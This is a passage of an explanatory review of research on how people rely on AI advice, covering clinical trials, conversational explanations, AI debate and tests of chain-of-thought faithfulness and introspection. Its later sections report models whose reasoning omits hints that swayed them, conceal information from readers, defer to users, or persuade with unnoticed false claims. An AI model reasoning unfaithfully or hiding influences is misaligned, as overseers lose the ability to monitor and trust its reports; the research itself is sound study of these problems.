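The explanations did contain a warning. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But clinicians still had to work out that the model was relying on bone density in a highlighted area, which is the interpretability gap that Ghassemi and colleagues described. The trial's models predate today's language models, and a written sentence about bone density might have been easier to notice, but it might also have been easier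 to believe.

Later clinical work has not clearly overturned this result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without the AI, 87.7% after seeing its prediction, and 88.5% after it also highlighted parts of the scan. According to the review, the last increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons always saw the highlights last, so even a real increase might have come from looking at the scan again.

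Some clinical experiments can't show whether people catch mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so the benefit could have come entirely from people following the advice more often. The review of medical imaging includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated one type of highlighting highly for trust and clarity, but those ratings don't show how the clinicians would respond to a wrong diagnosis. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

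Telling people about a system's weaknesses before they use it may work better than expecting them to infer those weaknesses from its explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on people who receive wrong information from an AI. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice, but descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study might have done better if they had been told that the model was unreliable for patients over 80, though someone would first have had to discover the bias.

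### Sources and evidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on a language model's answers to factual questions, which they can check against other documents. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People also thought that answers with explanations were better, and asked fewer follow-up questions. Sources were more useful because they reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. People relied less on a wrong answer when they noticed that its explanation was inconsistent.

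Inconsistencies are a convenient warning sign because readers can find them without knowing the subject. If an explanation gives the required gap as 90 seconds in one sentence and 120 in another, at least one figure is wrong. But an explanation can be consistent and still be wrong, and a model that learned to write more carefully might stop contradicting itself without correcting its answers.

Blanchard and colleagues think that sources help because they make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. But checking can't fully explain the benefit. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering experiment in which people over-relied less on answers with sources, even though they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people were responding to the credibility of the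 sources rather than to their contents. The experimenters had made sure that the sources were correct and of high quality, but a language model that attached a respectable link to a false claim might get the same trust from people who never opened it.

In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach and removed the names of its sources. They asked 208 people to consider eight claims, such as whether a windmill could ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, and it was wrong about half of them. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage repeated in words. For each claim, participants decided whether to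 use the AI's verdict or do more research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so the results on trust and on evidence come from the same people.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
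| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues take this to suggest that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without it. Choosing more research is also easier than finding a mistake, because people can choose it when they are merely unsure.

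People who read an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. This could help an operator in a hurry, if the explanation describes the evidence accurately. Some participants said they had found errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. Others said they distrusted the AI when its verdict contradicted the documents, which they could notice only by reading the documents too.

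In early trials of the experiment, people had unlimited time to say whether each claim was true, and they tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI. Warren and colleagues then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim, which turned participants' attention back to the AI. Operators may not need the AI's verdict if they have time to read everything. Otherwise, they have to decide what to leave unread. Even with five minutes and the evidence one click away, participants used more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts.

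## Does conversation improve decisions or only win agreement?

Nearly all the explanations in those experiments were fixed texts or pictures, so people who favour dialogue can object that nobody could ask questions. TalkToModel let people ask questions, and they found facts about a model faster, but they never had to accept or reject its predictions. In more recent experiments that include that decision, talking with a single AI often makes people agree with it more, whether or not it is right. People judge better when two AIs argue opposite sides, particularly if they can trust the evidence the AIs quote.

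### Questions about a loan

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person reviewed ten applications, each of which listed eleven facts such as income, loan amount and credit history. They decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and decided again.

The participants were in five groups. The first saw only the AI's prediction. The second also had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and a way to change the application and run the AI again. The third got the same tools through a chatbot with buttons instead of free typing. The fourth group's chatbot also steered people back to the three facts they had relied on in their first decision. The fifth group could type any question to an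 agent running on GPT-4, which used the same tools and explained the results in its own words.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Steering chatbot | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

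The fall in RSR is alarming. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, those who saw only its prediction kept their answer more than half the time, while those who could question the GPT-4 agent kept theirs about one time in nine. All four groups with explanations had a significantly lower RSR than the group without, and the agent's users had a significantly lower RSR than the dashboard's users. Yet accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.059).

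The averages in the table show how both can be true. Out of 100 predictions, 70 are right and 30 are wrong. People decide correctly when they accept a right prediction or reject a wrong one, so

agreement = right predictions accepted + wrong predictions accepted

accuracy = right predictions accepted + (30 − wrong predictions accepted)

Solving these for people who saw only the prediction gives about 53 right predictions accepted and 21 wrong ones. With the agent, the figures are about 61 and 28, so its users gained 8 correct decisions and lost 7. They accepted 28 of the 30 wrong predictions (93%) and 61 of the 70 right ones (87%), so their agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. The button chatbot's users did better, with 10 gained and 5 lost. But every group would have done better by accepting every prediction, which would have made them right 70% of the time.

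He and colleagues found no significant difference between people who used the dashboard and the two chatbots in how well they thought they understood the system. This does not support the claim in their abstract that the conversational interface can give people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard does. They also compared the three facts each person named as most important with the ranking from a feature attribution method. The agent's users matched this ranking significantly less well than the other three groups with explanations, even though they could ask anything and had spent the longest. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something much better than they do.

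The experiment has weaknesses. He and colleagues added the agent in a follow-up they had not preregistered. It differed from the button chatbot in two ways, because people could type freely and the answers were more fluent, so nobody can tell which difference caused the harm. Each person faced only three wrong predictions, which makes individual RSRs very rough. The task also gave people little to check, since all five tools explained the AI's prediction and none could confirm that an applicant would repay. Conversation might work better for a landing order, which a controller can compare with the radar.

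Still, the agent got its answers by running real tools on the real model. This safeguard seemed to make TalkToModel trustworthy, but it did not stop these people from accepting wrong predictions.

### Why talking to an AI is persuasive

AI is now better than elite debaters at persuading people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and then tried to change strangers' opinions by text. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, they moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

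Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction cut the factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also could not tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

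These were political opinions, which have no correct answers to check against, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. Nobody would give a runway adviser that instruction, but one that answers every question with 300 words of figures could have the same effect without anyone intending it. The effect on opinions mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a controller with six minutes to decide would have to act before it faded.

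Asking a chatbot more questions doesn't do much to protect people from its errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot after researchers had planted believable errors in its responses. Some of the people who let the most errors through had hesitated and asked follow-up questions, then accepted the error anyway. Those who let the fewest through tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified the chatbot's response. This doesn't prove that those habits helped, because careful people may be more likely both to work this way and to catch errors.

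A follow-up question can fail, though. Suppose the runway adviser again has the wrong speed for B. A controller who asks how fast B is going will get that same wrong speed. It fits everything else she has heard from the adviser, so she would need another source to discover the mistake.

### Clinicians working through a case with an AI

Trials with clinicians, who bring their own knowledge to the conversation, look more encouraging, although the first showed hardly any effect. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases, some with GPT-4 and others without. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, but talking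 with it did not persuade the physicians to adopt its answers.

The same review describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the cases and scoring from the trial by Goh and colleagues, but customised GPT-4 to act as a collaborator. It gave its own diagnoses, listed where they agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticised both sets. The physician could then discuss the case with it. Of the 70 physicians, 27 could use the AI from the start and 43 wrote their own answers first.

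| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then consulted the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who consulted the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than the 75% baseline. That baseline comes from the second group's own first answers, and no group worked without the AI throughout, so some of the second group's improvement could have come from taking another look at the case. No group received the AI's diagnoses without the comparison or the chance to talk, so the trial can't show that collaboration caused the improvement. The physicians were also more used to AI than those in the earlier trial: 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

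The discussion may have contributed little. Of the 43 physicians who answered first, 14 typed nothing beyond the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading the AI's response. Most of the effect may have come from the side-by-side comparison, which shows a physician exactly where she and the AI disagree, so she doesn't have to think of the right question.

The scores for final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 of that group's cases and fell in 12. Since the AI scored higher than the physicians, they could have produced a similar ratio just by deferring to it more often. Everett and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI is systematically wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* provides some evidence on this. In that study, AI diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased outputs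 greatly reduced the benefit.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the physicians' answers were influencing the AI's, even though it had been instructed to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases where the physician had answered first, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list contained all three diagnoses that a physician had reached alone only 3% of the time. A physician could easily mistake the AI's repetition of her own ideas for a second opinion. An operator who wants independent advice should therefore get the AI's answer before telling it her own, even if she writes hers down first.

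### Two AIs on opposite sides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a different kind of conversation, called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. They meant it as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, which would give the AI arguing for the correct answer an advantage.

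Three experiments have compared debate between AIs with advice from a single AI, using human judges and questions with two possible answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the AIs could read and the judges could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views and half sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life.

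| Judges' accuracy | One AI adviser | Two AIs debating |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (60% with no AI) | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, before and after | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, before and after | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage. The researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time to match a debate, in which one side is always wrong. A useful AI would be wrong far less often. But the results still show how a conversation affects people when the AI is wrong, which is when they most need protection.

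Rahman and colleagues report those cases separately. When judges were wrong at first and the adviser argued for the right answer, 74.7% ended up right, a RAIR of about 0.75. When judges were right at first and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% stayed right, an RSR of about 0.49. Among judges with mainstream views, debate turned a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% for the single adviser.

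Persuasiveness also has a different effect in a debate. Khan and colleagues made the AIs more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and keep the one most likely to win. With language models as judges, this made verdicts more accurate when two AIs debated, but less accurate when a single AI advised the judge. If this is also true of people, an opponent may be the best answer to the problem that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because a second AI would have the job of finding the false claims among the many that the first one makes.

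Khan and colleagues let some judges ask questions after each round, while others read a finished transcript. The two groups did equally well. This result challenges the usual argument for dialogue, which rests mainly on the operator's ability to ask questions. In these debates, the opposing debater was probably already asking what a sensible judge would have asked.

The evidence matters as much as the format. In the story experiment, software checked each quotation against the text and marked whether it was genuine. Khan and colleagues expect that without this check, an AI arguing for the wrong answer could invent another version of the story. The check may also explain why even their single adviser helped, although judges who know nothing about a story can learn something from almost any quotation.

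Carro and colleagues did not give judges verified quotations, and the judges reached only 57.6% accuracy with debate, when guessing would give 50%. The judges also started at a disadvantage, because the study was designed so that about half of them held a false belief about the subject. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions that the AIs had not debated, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support that claim (*p* = 1.0).

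The earlier results that Carro and colleagues review were also mixed. Short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Debate also did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no information the judge lacked.

### Evidence without a recommendation

An AI could also argue both sides itself. Tim Miller, who made the case for contrastive explanations, proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it "evaluative AI". The system can help to rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person chooses which to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. The system need not recommend anything, and without a recommendation the person has nothing to agree with automatically.

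*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) turned this into a working system using the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose 60% of borrowers who repay have a clean credit record, compared with 20% of those who default. A clean record then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.10, in favour of repayment. If 20% of those who repay and 40% of those who default asked for an unusually large loan, a large loan has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.69. If the two facts are otherwise unrelated, the weights add up to 0.41, which multiplies the odds of repayment by 1.5. A loan officer who sees both weights can also adjust them. If she knows the applicant needs a large loan only because he is buying a house with his sister, she can give less weight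 to the size of the loan.

In two experiments, people who used this system decided more accurately and over-relied less than people who got a recommendation with an explanation, though they under-relied slightly more. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in a separate experiment. Its system showed the evidence only on request, and people made little use of it. Operators may also make little use of any dialogue that waits for their questions.

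The steering chatbot in the loan experiment was another attempt at evaluative AI, and it did not improve trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary chatbot. But it was a weak test of Miller's idea, which was to remove the influence of a recommendation. People still saw the AI's prediction, and the chatbot only reminded them of their own reasons while they explored it.

### Making people think first

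Zana Buçinca and colleagues took a blunter approach in 2021, which they called cognitive forcing. The interface makes people either commit to an answer before seeing the AI's or wait before seeing it. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people who might otherwise act on their first impression. DARPA wanted FACT, its project on conversations with AI, to create similar friction.

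*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found significantly less over-reliance with cognitive forcing functions than with ordinary explanations. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, so operators might look for ways around them.

The effect is also less dependable than it first seemed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably the people forcing was meant to help.

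Committing to an answer first is also not enough to protect people from wrong advice in a conversation. Everyone in the loan experiment gave an answer before seeing the AI's prediction, including the people who later kept only about one in nine of their correct answers against wrong advice. Writing down an answer made them think about the application once, but it gave them no new reason to doubt what the agent told them next.

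In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did no better overall than those who started with the AI, and scored 8.9% lower on final diagnoses and next steps. When the AI is better than the person, anything that encourages people to keep their own answers can make them less accurate.

Danry and colleagues tried a milder kind of friction, in which the AI phrases its explanation as a question. A runway adviser could ask, "Is 60 seconds enough behind an aircraft of this size?" instead of stating that B is too close to A. The researchers report that questions improved people's judgement of logic more than causal explanations did. Drosos, Sarkar and Toronto (2025) cite this result in *It makes you think*, their work on provoking critical thought. The result makes sense for logic, where a reader has everything needed to find the answer. A question is less helpful to someone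 who lacks the relevant facts, and it can steer people just as an assertion can. If the adviser asks only about A and B, the controller may not think about aircraft C.

### A better conversation for the runway

Together, these experiments favour a short exchange of opposing arguments, with evidence the operator can check, over an open-ended chat with one fluent adviser. In the runway example, one AI might argue for delaying B by 30 seconds and another for a different plan. Each would get perhaps 50 words, and software would link every figure to its source, such as the radar or the table of required gaps.

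Suppose the first AI has the wrong speed for B. A second AI with access to the radar could win the argument by pointing this out, and the controller could confirm it by looking at the screen. She would not need to think of asking about the speed herself. But a second AI that had received the same wrong speed would not notice the error.

The exchange would have to be ready in advance, because the debates about COVID-19 took around 11 minutes each and B lands in six minutes. Since judges who read a finished transcript did as well as those who asked questions, the system could prepare both arguments and show them together. Questions would still be useful for information that neither AI could have, such as the radio report the controller heard about the sick passenger.

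Debating every piece of advice would be a mistake. If a judge who is right 88% of the time after a debate decided every case herself, she would do worse than an adviser who is right 97% of the time. Debate makes more sense for cases where independently built AIs already disagree. Hill and Blair would send those cases to a human investigator, and a debate would at least show the investigator the best argument on each side and the evidence behind it.

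## Does the AI's account match how it reached its answer?

A judge can learn from an AI debater's argument even if the AI reached its answer in some other way, because the judge weighs the argument against the evidence. But a controller who asks the runway adviser "How did you get 30 seconds?" wants to know what happened inside the system, and the reply may not describe that.

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, computing each from the text so far. When the controller asks for its reasons, the model produces its reply the same way, starting from the traffic data, its own advice and her question. Traces of the earlier computation may influence the reply, but nothing in the procedure makes the reply describe that computation. Psychological research by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), cited in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), describes a similar problem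 in people, who tend to make up explanations for their own behaviour.

The chain of thought looks more promising, because the model writes it before the answer and the answer can depend on it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can still be unfaithful. The model may already have chosen an answer and be writing a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, but produce words that don't reflect that computation. Or its choice of words may encode information that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice. Careful reading won't reliably reveal any of these problems, so researchers change the input or the chain of thought and see how this affects the answer.

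### Two tests

Feature attributions are easier to test than text explanations because they are claims about numbers. TalkToModel tests them by adding noise to the top-ranked inputs, and another way is to replace those inputs altogether. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant an 80% chance of repaying, and an attribution method ranks income and existing debt highest among ten inputs. Either test would alter income and debt, then measure how much the 80% prediction changes.

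1. Replace those two inputs with neutral values, such as the average for all applicants, and leave the other eight alone.
2. Run the model again. If the predicted probability is now 55%, it has fallen by 25 percentage points.
3. Do the same with two inputs picked at random. If the probability falls by only 5 points, the top-ranked inputs mattered more.
4. Repeat this for many applicants and average the results.

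The test can mislead when inputs overlap. If the application also lists monthly debt repayments, replacing the debt figure alone may leave the output unchanged, even though the model uses that figure. The altered application may also describe somebody who couldn't exist, and the model's output for that person may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

For a chain of thought, researchers can plant a cause and see whether the text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this as follows:

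1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records the answer.
2. The model gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

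If 200 answers change to the hinted option and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 120 of them, the rate is 60%. In the other 80, the chain of thought may give scientific reasons for C and never mention the professor.

The hint may not have caused some of those 80. Any change to the wording of a question can change a model's answer, and with four options, about a third of random switches would land on the hinted one. The test also covers only the influences that a researcher thought to plant.

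Other tests alter the chain of thought itself. If researchers cut it short or insert a mistake and the answer stays the same, the answer probably didn't depend on the chain. If they reword the chain without changing its meaning and the model does worse, the model was relying on something in the exact wording. Davies and Bearman recommend a set of tests because no single test detects all three kinds of unfaithfulness.

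### What the hint tests found

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that language models' answers shifted towards an option supposedly favoured by an expert, but their chains of thought didn't mention the expert's preference. Those models predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two reasoning models. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

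Young's own experiment covered 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. In 10,276 cases a hint changed the answer, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no strong relationship to their size, and differed greatly by kind of hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
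| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. For the table, another language model judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A second method accepted certain key phrases as sufficient evidence and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. This produced an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test, but Young's hints were more explicit and the criteria differed. Comparing rates across studies therefore can't show progress.

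The low figures for the first two hints should worry operators, who often supply similar hints, for example when a physician tells the AI her provisional diagnosis or a controller mentions what a colleague would do. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's diagnoses often repeated the physician's own, and the hint tests suggest that the AI's account might not mention this influence.

An operator may also see less than the researchers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the chain of thought with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed a model's choice. In 55.4% of them, only the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither did. Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. Showing operators the whole chain of thought is a poor remedy because it is long. Its typical length in Young's experiment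 ranged from 827 to 3,818 word fragments, depending on the model. Software could search it for signs of outside influence and show operators only those passages.

Developers' reports on their newest models are incomplete. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to October 2026 and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, although less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than its predecessor's.

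*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more practical test, which is whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do on similar questions. A second model makes the predictions, once with the explanation and once without:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 8 percentage points. The paper reports that models' explanations improve these predictions. This is useful to operators, who often care more about when the system will fail than about how it works.

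But an average gain can hide the cases that matter most. Someone who relied on the false rationale from the adviser that always outputs 30 seconds would predict its output perfectly for pairs 60 seconds apart, until the required gap changed.

### What models can report about themselves

A faithful account would be easier to get if models had what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing their own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You can tell you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your behaviour.

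Some reports that seem to show a model has privileged access to its own workings are guesses from public evidence. For example, a model's "temperature" setting controls how random its choice of words is. When a model was asked about this setting, its answers followed the style of its text, which any reader could have judged, rather than the actual setting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did this better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

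Lindsey altered a model's internal state directly by adding a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as writing in capitals, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials it named the concept. Singh and colleagues point out that the state was unusual in every trial with an added pattern, so the model could have been detecting anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any internal interference, and four open models often reported interference anyway. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, so his results may still hold for those. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since found internal components that affect whether a model reports interference, and where. This supports a causal link between state and report, at least for this artificial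 task.

The most detailed evidence is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said "rugby".

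They then split the model's full representation of a concept into a part made of these word patterns and a remainder. The first part typically captured only 6–7% of the variance in the representation. Yet swapping that part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. Most of what the model represented about a concept therefore had little effect on what it reported.

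A model's report can also differ from what it is doing. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers caused this mismatch, so the experiment doesn't show how often one arises naturally.

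The reportable patterns take part in some of Claude's reasoning. When Claude worked out how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, it used "spider" as an intermediate step, and when the researchers replaced that pattern with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they suppressed all the reportable patterns, Claude almost stopped being able to do multi-step reasoning but still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Claude might therefore be able to give an honest report of a plan with several steps, but not of a quick classification. None of these experiments tested whether Claude gives the right steps when someone asks why it reached an answer. The method is also approximate and covers only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies models' internals, has independently replicated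 some of the findings on an open model.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't describe their own computations accurately, developers could train them to. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They removed the hint, ran the model again and recorded whether and how its answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results.

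On questions it had not seen, the trained copy predicted the exact result 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The untrained model rarely predicted that removing the hint would change the result, although the result changed in about half the cases. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 58.1% after the same training on Qwen's results. This suggests that the copy used information about Qwen that another model lacks.

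The training worked because the researchers could find the right explanation by removing the hint. Nobody has a comparable way to find out why a model recommended one plan over another. Where such a check does exist, an operator hardly needs the model's account, since software can remove the input and run the model again. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings people must always validate models' self-descriptions with more rigorous methods.

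*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write chains of thought from which another model can predict their behaviour. In one example, a model had changed its answer to a moral question to match the user's opinion, and its chain of thought didn't mention the user. After the training, it gave reasons for its original answer, then stated that it was deferring to the user. An operator who wants a second opinion needs to know when the model is deferring to them. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that methods like this improve one measure of faithfulness and may not improve others.

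Training can also make a model's account of its reasoning less accurate. According to Davies and Bearman, penalising certain content in the chain of thought can teach a model to leave out the text that reveals a behaviour while continuing the behaviour itself.

### When an operator needs a faithful account

Faithful explanations are hard to obtain, but operators may not always need them. Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to an individual decision, though their claim does not cover other uses of explanations, such as debugging and auditing. Whether they are right depends on what the operator can check and what she knows about the system.

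Fok and Weld are right about cases where the operator can check the answer. A controller can safely use a proposed landing order if every gap is long enough and the times agree with the radar, even if the adviser's account of how it found the order is entirely made up. An accurate account would not make the order safe if a gap were too short.

She would need to know more about the system before she stopped checking. A faithful account could show her that the adviser always outputs 30 seconds, but so could a test with different gaps, which someone else can run before her shift.

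A loan officer can't check in advance whether an applicant will default, but she can judge the AI's argument on its merits, whether or not it influenced the AI's answer. If the argument is that the applicant's rent is about to double, and the lease confirms it, she has learned something useful.

She needs faithfulness when she wants to know how much weight to give the prediction itself. Suppose a colleague has written in the file that he expects a default, and the AI predicts one too. If the colleague and the AI are each right 80% of the time, make independent mistakes, and default and repayment were equally likely at the start, their agreement makes a default 94% likely:

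(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

If the AI simply followed the colleague's note, its prediction adds no new evidence and the figure stays at 80%. A rationale that cites the applicant's debts but omits the note would lead her to count the colleague's opinion twice.

In this case, she needs a faithful account of which inputs affected the prediction, but not of the whole computation. She shouldn't rely on the model for that account, because models seldom acknowledge this kind of influence. The bank's software could remove the note and run the AI again, which applies the hint test to a live case. It would be simpler never to give the AI the note.

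Fok and Weld reasonably reply that people may not use faithful information well. They cite studies in which people made no significantly better decisions with models they could follow directly than with after-the-fact explanations of opaque models. This is a stronger argument against showing the officer a list of ten faithful feature scores than against telling her in one sentence that the prediction changes when the software removes her colleague's note.

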